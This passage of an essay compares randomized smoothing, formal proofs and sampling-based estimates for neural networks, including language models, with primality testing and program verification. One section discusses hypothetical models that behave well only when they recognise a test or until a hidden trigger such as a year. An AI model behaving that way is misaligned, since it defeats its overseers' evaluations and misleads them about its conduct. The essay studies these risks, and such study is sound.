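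Defenders of the specification can answer that it is a minimum requirement. A classifier that mistakes a horse for a ship after a change nobody notices has a fault, whether or not an attacker ever exploits it. Bartoldson and colleagues criticise the radius but still find it worrying that nobody can meet the requirement on such a simple data set, because this suggests that making much larger models robust may be impractical. The objection about labels is also weaker at 2/255, where each value can change only a quarter as much as at 8/255.

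However, a network that meets the requirement does not necessarily categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports this finding, based on tests of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and 17 more from RobustBench.

Verifiers can also work with changes other than pixel changes. If a formula describes how a picture changes as the camera moves, the verifier can treat the camera's position as the input. The moving-camera benchmark in the 2025 competition worked this way, and α,β-CROWN decided almost all of its instances. But someone has to write the formula, and nobody has one for every way fog, dirt or a new camera can alter a photograph. A tester can collect such photographs and run the network on them without a formula.

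## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee obtained by sampling

A verifier has to analyse a network's units, so it works only on small networks or ones trained to make the analysis easier. Randomized smoothing instead runs the network on many noisy copies of a picture, and a theorem turns the share of copies that get the same answer into a guarantee. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first proposed it as a defence with a proof, under the name PixelDP. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the best possible guarantee for normally distributed noise.

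### From votes to a radius

The method can start from any classifier $f$. It adds independent noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ answers with the class that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\bigl[f(x + \eta) = c\bigr], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The guarantee applies when the total change to a picture, rather than the change to each value, stays within a limit. The total is measured as the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values rescaled from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can change one colour value by 255 steps, 100 values by 25 or 1,000 values by 8.

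Suppose that $f$ gives the winning class for a share of at least $p$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p$ is more than one half. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every picture closer than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function.

The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the original picture, and changing the picture moves the cloud. The attacker does best if $f$ switches class at a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Since a share $p$ of the cloud lies on the near side, the boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the centre. The majority changes only when the centre crosses the boundary, so the attacker has to move the picture by at least this distance, which is $R$. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other classifier with the same $p$ lets a smaller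 change flip the majority, and that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone.

### What a certificate costs

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely class, then 100,000 new ones to count how often the network predicted that class. From the count, the program calculates a lower bound on $p$ that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. If the bound is not above one half, the program abstains.

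Take $\sigma = 0.5$, and suppose that all 100,000 copies get the same answer. With a true share of $p$, this would happen with probability $p^{100{,}000}$. The lower bound is the value at which that probability equals the error allowance:

$$p = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993, \qquad R = 0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 0.5 \times 3.81 \approx 1.9.$$

More copies increase the radius, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before:

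| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

A radius of 3 would take about seven billion copies. These figures are for the best case, in which every copy gets the same answer. If 1,000 of the 100,000 copies get a different answer, the radius drops to just under 1.15. If the true share of copies that get the most common answer is 99%, no number of copies can raise the radius above 1.16.

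The alternative is to add more noise, since the radius is proportional to $\sigma$, but the classifier then has to recognise noisier pictures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of unchanged pictures with $\sigma = 0.25$ but only 44% with $\sigma = 1$.

Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds to compute on one graphics processor. A prediction without a certified radius needs far fewer noisy copies of the picture. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of pictures.

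### Compared with Miller–Rabin

Random testing of an ordinary network gives no worst-case guarantee, because a faulty network may fail on an arbitrarily small share of inputs. With smoothing, if some change shorter than $R$ would alter the smoothed classifier's answer, each noisy copy of the input has a probability of at least $1 - \Phi(R/\sigma)$ of disagreeing with that answer. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.5, this minimum is 16%. Each copy that agrees therefore multiplies the bound on the error probability by 0.84, much as each round of Miller–Rabin multiplies it by a quarter. If 321 copies all agree, the bound is $2^{-80}$, the same as after 40 rounds of Miller–Rabin. For a radius of 1.9, the minimum is only 0.007%, and reaching the same bound takes about 770,000 copies.

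Both theorems cover every input, including one an attacker has chosen, as long as the attacker can't predict the random choices. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the whole network, but that the program draws new noise for every query. A program that reused a known random seed would make its noise predictable, as GMP did with its bases.

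The usual error allowance of one in a thousand is far looser than cryptographers would accept. Tightening it to $2^{-80}$ only reduces the radius certified by 100,000 unanimous votes from 1.91 to 1.63.

One failed round of the primality test proves that a number is composite, whereas in randomized smoothing, one noisy copy classified differently from the majority only shrinks the certified radius. An attacker can also alter a picture so that the vote is nearly tied, which makes the smoothed classifier abstain.

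Miller–Rabin also tests the number itself, whereas smoothing certifies $g$, a different and usually less accurate classifier than $f$. Smoothing does not make $f$ any more robust. A cryptographer tests a prime once and may use it for years, but a smoothed classifier needs a new sample for every picture.

Finally, a user of Miller–Rabin chooses only the number of rounds, and more are always safer, but a user of smoothing must also choose $\sigma$, and no value suits every radius. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report that a CIFAR-10 classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ had a certified accuracy of 57% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 1. With $\sigma = 1$, it had 32% at radius 0.5 and 19% at radius 1. They let a second smoothed network choose $\sigma$ for each image, and proved that the guarantee still holds if $\sigma$ is constant throughout the certified radius. The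 proofs are formalized in Lean. With the second network, a certificate takes 23 seconds instead of 14.

### Denoisers and the results on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certified radius is useful only if the classifier can label noisy pictures correctly. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy pictures. Hadi Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The pair counts as one base classifier, so the guarantee still applies.

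Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that existing diffusion models were already good denoisers. These models generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, so they are trained to remove noise of many strengths. Carlini and colleagues combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier, 857 million parameters in total, and trained neither. They ran the denoiser only once on each noisy copy, because repeated steps tended to add details that belonged to another class.

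*DensePure* denoises each copy in several steps, repeats this and takes a vote. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses a single step but trains the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to denoise and classify.

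A competing method, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), needs no sampling. Its networks have up to two billion parameters, and their outputs for two inputs can't differ by more than the $\ell_2$ distance between those inputs. A single run therefore certifies the answer, as with SortNet. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, using the best noise level at each radius for methods that offer a choice.

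| Method | Year | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 2019 | 16 | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| *DensePure* | 2022 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Lei and colleagues | 2025 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 2025 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
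| Sun and colleagues | 2025 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | – |
| Hu and colleagues, no sampling | 2026 | – | 22.4 | – | – |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the classifiers and test pictures differ. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified just 100 pictures, so their 64% has a margin of error of about nine points. When Lei and colleagues ran *DensePure* with a weaker classifier, it reached only 64.6% at radius 0.5. Still, the table shows no clear gain in accuracy since 2022.

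The time per certificate has fallen much more. On the same type of processor, Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes per picture for *DensePure*, nearly four minutes for Carlini and colleagues' method, and six seconds for a smaller version of their own method, which reached 62.6% at radius 0.5.

Sampling is therefore by far the most accurate of the methods that give a guarantee. But it is also slower, since smoothing needs thousands of runs to produce a certificate that Hu and colleagues' network gives in one. In primality testing, sampling is the faster option, and Miller–Rabin takes much less time than a proof.

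### The limit for small changes to every pixel

An attacker who changes every colour value by the full $\ell_\infty$ radius $\epsilon$ moves the picture an $\ell_2$ distance of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values. For CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.43, and 8/255 to 1.74.

At the smaller radius, smoothing does as well as exact verification. Carlini and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier reached a certified accuracy of 65.5% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, which covers every change of up to 2/255. Melis and colleagues reached 65.1% at 2/255 with a much smaller network and without extra training data. Smoothing does badly at the larger radius. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.75, compared with SortNet's 40.4% at 8/255.

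ImageNet pictures are usually cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 colour values. If all of them change equally, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 allows each to change by less than one step of 1/255. RobustBench uses an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 for ImageNet, which lets every value change by up to four steps. Covering all such changes would take an $\ell_2$ radius of 6.1. Even with $\sigma = 1$ and 100,000 unanimous votes, the largest radius that smoothing can certify is 3.8.

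A different kind of noise can't fix this. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that certifies a radius of $\epsilon$ for every base classifier must have a variance of at least order $d\epsilon^2$ in 99% of the pixel values. For large enough $d$, that much noise hides the image. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that for a broad class of noise the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), normally distributed noise is the best choice, up to a constant factor, for any method that uses only the share of votes. Improving on it by more than that factor would require more information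 about the network.

Cohen and colleagues point out, however, that a higher-resolution image of the same scene remains recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger $\sigma$.

### Why smoothing has not become machine learning's Miller–Rabin

Recent papers describe practical use as a goal still held back by the amount of computation required. In November 2026 Zargarbashi and colleagues wrote that certificates of this kind are "often too expensive for deployment", even with only 2,000 runs per input. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the same problem on small devices such as those in robots. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to a security task, but only in an experiment on research data. The attacks in that experiment did less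 damage than the certificates allowed for, so an engineer who relied on the attacks alone would have seen little reason to compute the certificates.

The main reason is probably the difference in computing time. Forty rounds of Miller–Rabin take a hundredth of a second, so skipping most of them saves almost no time. Running a classifier once per picture instead of 10,000 times saves 99.99% of the computation, and the answer is usually more accurate on unchanged pictures.

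The guarantees also differ in how closely they match what the user needs. Miller–Rabin tests whether a number is prime, which is what a cryptographer needs to know. The user of a classifier needs correct answers, but smoothing, like a verifier, guarantees only that an answer is stable under small changes to the input.

This is evidence against premise 4 of the warning, which compares testing networks to Miller–Rabin. The closest counterpart to Miller–Rabin is randomized smoothing, which is itself a guarantee that is demanding to obtain. Users can decline it and test the plain network instead, without any theorem.

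Researchers are trying to reduce the computation by weakening or approximating the guarantee. Lin and colleagues replace most of the runs with a calculation that treats the network as nearly linear around the picture. This makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices, but the certificate then depends on how good the approximation is.

Zargarbashi and colleagues instead train a faster test to replace the certificate, using ordinary pictures from the same source as those the classifier will see. They guarantee that the test wrongly approves at most 5% of future pictures on average, even if an attacker alters each picture within the radius. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the test approved 56% of pictures, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and the total number of runs per picture fell from 2,000 to 51. Like Damgård and colleagues' result for random primes, this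 bound holds on average, not for each input.

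## Language models: proofs, samples and estimates

Certificates for image classifiers depend on a distance between pictures, and text has no comparable distance. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around a step called attention. For each token, attention takes a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the text.

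### What stands in the way of a proof

Size is the most obvious obstacle. Exact verifiers already fail to decide many properties of transformers with 76,000 parameters, and a large language model can have a trillion. Attention is also harder to bound than a ReLU unit, because it multiplies numbers that all vary with the input.

The inputs are a separate problem, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens. An engineer could restrict the proof to a small region, such as all versions of a prompt with a few words replaced by synonyms, but attackers can rewrite the whole prompt. A small edit, such as inserting the word "not", can also change the right answer.

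Finally, nobody has an exact specification of harm or honesty. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests using a second model as the definition. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES". This definition is precise, but a proof would have to cover both networks. It would also establish only what GPT-4 answers about the code. Honesty is even harder to specify, because it depends on how a model's answer relates to what the model internally represents as true.

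One way to deal with the size of the network is to describe it with a simpler machine. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes weighted automata, which move between states as they read a text and have a number attached to each move. Mathematicians know how to analyse such machines, but a proof about the automaton applies to the transformer only to the extent that the two behave alike.

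Proofs about large language models exist for single prompts. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, and the model gives the exact probability of each branch. *BEAVER* (2025) uses these probabilities to bound the chance that an answer breaks a rule, with no statistical error. Suppose a program has explored answers with a total probability of 0.75, and those that break the rule account for 0.05. The unexplored answers account for the other 0.25, so the probability of breaking the rule lies between 0.05 and 0.30. A program must be able to check the rule, and each new prompt needs a new calculation.

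### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a lower limit on a transformer's accuracy across all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models answer 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs correctly.

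The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and each additional number in the list would multiply the work by more than 64. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. In this model, attention gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number smaller by one, so 40 gets about 12 times the weight of 38. The layer then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest dominates.

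Each proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program computes a figure from the model's weights, and the theorem is that, for any weights, this figure is at most the model's true accuracy. The theorem needs proving only once, so the length of the proof for a particular model is roughly the number of operations the program performs on it.

One program uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a model picks out the largest number when the distracting numbers are all copies of one distractor, and this holds for each distractor in turn, then it also picks out the largest when the distractors are mixed. The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the list and one other. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than trying every input, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

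Another 100 of the 102 strategies avoid going through all combinations of three numbers by finding worst cases for two numbers at a time and adding them up. The table shows a selection, with averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92 |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3 |
| Two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ | 70.2 |
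| The same, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9 |
| Simplified attention | $2^{22}$ | 67.5 |
| Simplified attention and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0 |
| Simplified direct path, crudest error bound | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003 |

The direct path is the connection that bypasses attention. Shortening the proof from $2^{25}$ to $2^{21}$ operations, a factor of 16, lowers the proved accuracy by 25 points. As with interval bounds, the loss arises because the worst cases for different parts of the network may require different inputs. The averaging trick reduces this loss by moving the average of one term into the other, so that the program looks for a worst case only in what remains.

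Understanding the model better also helped. In these networks, one simple pattern in the attention weights is about 620 times stronger than the next. Some proofs keep only that pattern and bound everything else. These proofs gave better results on models where the pattern was more dominant.

The method fails when many small errors accumulate. The attention pattern is the product of several matrices. Keeping only the main component of the whole product leaves a small error. But if each matrix is simplified separately, the proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the proved accuracy uninformative. For example, 10,000 errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 1 if their signs are random, but to 100 in the worst case.

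Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless noise" and suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, short proofs about large networks may not exist, however well people understand the networks. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. They left it to later work to study larger models and the standard components their transformers lacked. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up studies, from 2024 and 2025, and presents the method mainly as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

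### Certificates from samples

Random samples can also give a guarantee about average behaviour, and the size of the model then hardly matters. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure. An engineer defines a distribution of prompts, such as prompts meant to elicit harm, draws some independently and counts the safe answers. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula, converts the count into limits on the true probability of a safe answer. If all 299 prompts in a sample get safe answers, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of prompts from that distribution would get safe answers.

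This guarantee requires almost no work beyond the testing itself. Anyone who draws test prompts at random from a stated source also gets the certificate, so premise 1 of the warning, that the stronger guarantee takes far more work, is false here. But the guarantee is weak because it is subject to the same $3/N$ limit as flight testing. Showing that fewer than one prompt in a million gets a harmful answer would take three million prompts without a failure.

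The answers also have to be judged safe or harmful, and when there are millions of them, another model usually does this. Suppose this judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a million answers contain 100 harmful ones. The judge flags 90 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a way to certify models with an imperfect judge by measuring the judge against human labels. Any bias in those labels carries over to the certificate, and the paper warns against relying on such certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

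*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) certifies the judge instead. It bounds how often the judge will be wrong on new prompts and answers, using the judge's results on a sample and the length of the code needed to reconstruct the judge. A judge made by changing only a few of an existing model's weights has a short code, because the code just describes the changes. The bound assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the sample.

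That assumption fails when an adversary chooses the prompt. A model that answers 99.9% of sampled prompts safely can still give a harmful answer every time to someone who has found a prompt that triggers one. OpenSSL's primality test had the same weakness, because its two rounds were enough for random numbers but not for composites an attacker had built.

Engineers can include known attacks in the distribution. *BEAVER* does this for a privacy test. It computes bounds for each sampled prompt and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the results. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are risky for each of the five models tested. Prompts with inconclusive bounds counted as not risky, so the true share may be higher. This certificate shows that the models are unsafe. A certificate of low risk from the same method would not cover attacks that someone invents later.

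*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts randomized smoothing to text, which gives a guarantee against an adversary. The program makes many randomly altered copies of a harmful prompt, has another model clean them up, and counts how many a detector recognises as harmful. If enough are, detection still works after an attacker replaces a limited number of tokens or adds a suffix of limited length. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt. The experiments used a million copies per prompt and 50 prompts per setting, and together took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. If those errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong could be as high as 39%.

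### Estimates derived from the weights

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity from its structure without proving how accurate the estimate is. For example, the argument that few composites should pass the Baillie–PSW test treats two conditions as independent.

*Competing with sampling* proposes to do the same for neural networks. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals. Suppose a program classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is about $10^{-18}$. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing one catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

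ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is derived from the network's structure rather than generalised from examples. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits as input, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs with the rest. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimate should change once the program making it has that explanation.

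The central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs of a network $M$ gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M]$, where the variance measures how much the output differs between inputs. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that allows a mechanistic estimate $G$ to do at least as well in about the same time:

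$$\bigl(G - \mathbb{E}[M]\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M].$$

This version is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the answer, so ARC's full version requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. The program has to be able to use the explanation, but people don't have to understand it. ARC hopes to build it up during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

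ARC expects a method that never does worse than random sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure. Its estimates would not be guaranteed by a proved bound, so users would have to trust them because similar estimates had been accurate before.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Sampling is weakest at estimating the probability of rare outputs. Wu and Hilton tested four other ways of doing this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python tokens, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. To find the true answers, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling with that many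 runs would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more likely, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{rare output}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{rare output}]\right].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the output occurs and 0 if not. If $q$ makes the relevant inputs 100,000 times as likely, an output with a probability of $10^{-7}$ occurs in 1% of the runs, and each occurrence is weighted by $10^{-5}$. Both methods find a suitable $q$ by following the gradient of the target token's score, much as an attack does.

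The other two methods extrapolate from the network's internal signals. The better one records the signals just before the output and splits each record into a component that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every component with every remainder, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is accurate only if the component and the remainder are independent.

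Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method. The simplest extrapolation, which fits a normal distribution, was barely better than always giving the same answer. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a network computed a cryptographic hash, finding an input for a given output would be infeasible, but estimating that output's probability would be easy because a good hash behaves like a random function.

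Many estimates in their comparison were exactly zero, which their error measure couldn't handle, so they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody knows these probabilities in practice. They designed an error measure that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

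They also introduced a new method that approaches the rare output in stages. If 1% of internal states pass a threshold, 1% of those pass a higher one, and so on, four stages are enough to reach a probability of $10^{-8}$. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because its estimates tend to be too high, a bias that someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer.

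All of these experiments concern a single output token, which a developer could simply block. Wu and Hilton say the behaviour people worry about probably involves long texts or actions in the outside world.

### Beating sampling without running the network

The methods above still run the network thousands of times. For some networks, ARC can now, without running them at all, get better estimates than sampling does. A single ReLU unit shows that this is possible. If its input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. A program can calculate that in a few steps, while an average over 10,000 random inputs is typically off by 0.006.

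Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extended such calculations to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. Their program starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the signals layer by layer. It describes each distribution by its cumulants, which are the averages, the variances and covariances, and further quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a better estimate.

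For a network with a fixed number of layers, each $n$ units wide, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$. The best version of the new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU units. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method needed as little as a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same accuracy.

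The method did even better on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a signal exceeds a high threshold, with about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs require. At probabilities around one in 570,000, where sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero, the method's relative error was below 30%.

Like a galactic algorithm, the method has a better growth rate that gives it an advantage only when the problem is large enough, but it overtakes sampling at ordinary network sizes if only arithmetic is counted. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the program for real hardware. Depth is a bigger problem, since the most detailed version already did worse than sampling with eight hidden layers of 256 units. *Announcing the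 ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest that ARC has since started to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has similar results for a few mathematical problems. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* includes random 3-SAT, where the task is to estimate the share of assignments that satisfy a formula. A clause with three alternatives rules out one assignment in eight, so a crude estimate for $m$ clauses is $(7/8)^m$. A better estimate has to account for variables that appear in several clauses.

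The main limitation is that the networks in these experiments had random weights. Training creates specific patterns that the method would miss, because it assumes that the signals are close to normally distributed. For trained networks, ARC's progress is on a much smaller scale. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list:

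- For a network with 10 parameters and a list of two numbers, a short calculation from the weights gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.
- For one with 32 parameters and three numbers, the researchers roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.
- For one with 432 parameters and ten numbers, they found out what some of the units do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but could not turn this into a competitive estimate of its 95.3% accuracy.

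ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. Exact verifiers can handle far larger trained networks, but they determine whether a failure is possible, not how often it happens.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers therefore release language models based on test results. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, reports how the model behaved when testers tried to elicit harmful answers or gave it opportunities to misbehave. Developers also train models on such situations and monitor the models in use. None of this proves how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

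Using tests to predict a model's behaviour in later use also assumes that it will behave the same way in both. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *returning to arc* that AI systems "are already fully aware that they are being evaluated". A model whose only goal was to be widely deployed would therefore behave well in every evaluation. Training against bad behaviour might not help, since it could also teach a model to avoid getting caught.

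Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. Then 3,000 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as the 150 it doesn't recognise, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use rises from 0.1% to 2%. If it recognises every test, the results place no limit on that rate. Primality tests don't have this problem, because a number's properties are the same whether or not it is being tested.

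More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. Suppose a model behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers would have to think of that trigger or find it by chance, whereas a proof that covered every input would include it. Wu and Hilton suggest that an estimate could help too, if it were based on a distribution of inputs that gave at least a tiny probability to every situation the model might meet. The estimate would have to be accurate for extremely rare events in a very large trained network, which no current method can do.

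Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's work as a backup for that case. He is confident that the behaviour of neural networks has good explanations, but thinks the chance that finding them will be feasible is below 50%. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

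## Conventional software and machine-written proofs

Programmers had to choose between proof and testing long before designers of neural networks did. In 1969 Tony Hoare published a logic for reasoning about programs. According to Communications of the ACM, he hoped engineers would one day prove the program, its compiler and the hardware correct, so that only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results.

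### The dispute of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked program verification in 1979, mainly because they thought nobody would read a program's proof. They also raised objections that apply even if a machine checks the proof. People's wishes for a program are informal, so no proof can cover the step from those wishes to an exact specification. Specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves, and they change constantly. Because changing one line can break a program, De Millo and his colleagues saw no reason why a proof should carry over to the next version. They concluded that verifying any system large enough for real work was basically impossible, however high the stakes.

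They also imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program meets its specification, but not what happens when it runs outside its design limits. They feared that people who believe a system cannot fail will remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had already left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

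According to Computational Complexity (2021), the paper reduced funding for program verification and discouraged students from entering the field. Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* the year the paper appeared. He later wrote that it made some excellent observations but compared sensible engineering without verification to a view of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification held. Lipton, one of the original critics, looked back with mixed feelings in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019). He still thought that a proof should explain why something is true, and he repeated the old objection by asking, "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

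### How software became reliable without proof

By the 1990s most software worked well enough, though almost none of it had been proved correct. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, admitted that unreliable software had turned out to be a far less serious problem than researchers had predicted. Professionally written programs still contained between one and ten errors per thousand lines. Yet software errors caused only about ten of the several thousand deaths that investigators had reliably linked to computers, mostly through wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

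Hoare's explanation was ordinary engineering: strictly managed design reviews, testing, fixing errors in products already in use, and over-engineering. He thought tests were most valuable as a check on the people and methods that produced the code, because a failed test should lead a company to correct the method as well as the program. Over-engineering included programs that searched a system's tables for implausible entries and reset them. In telephone exchanges, these programs increased the average time between crashes from hours to months.

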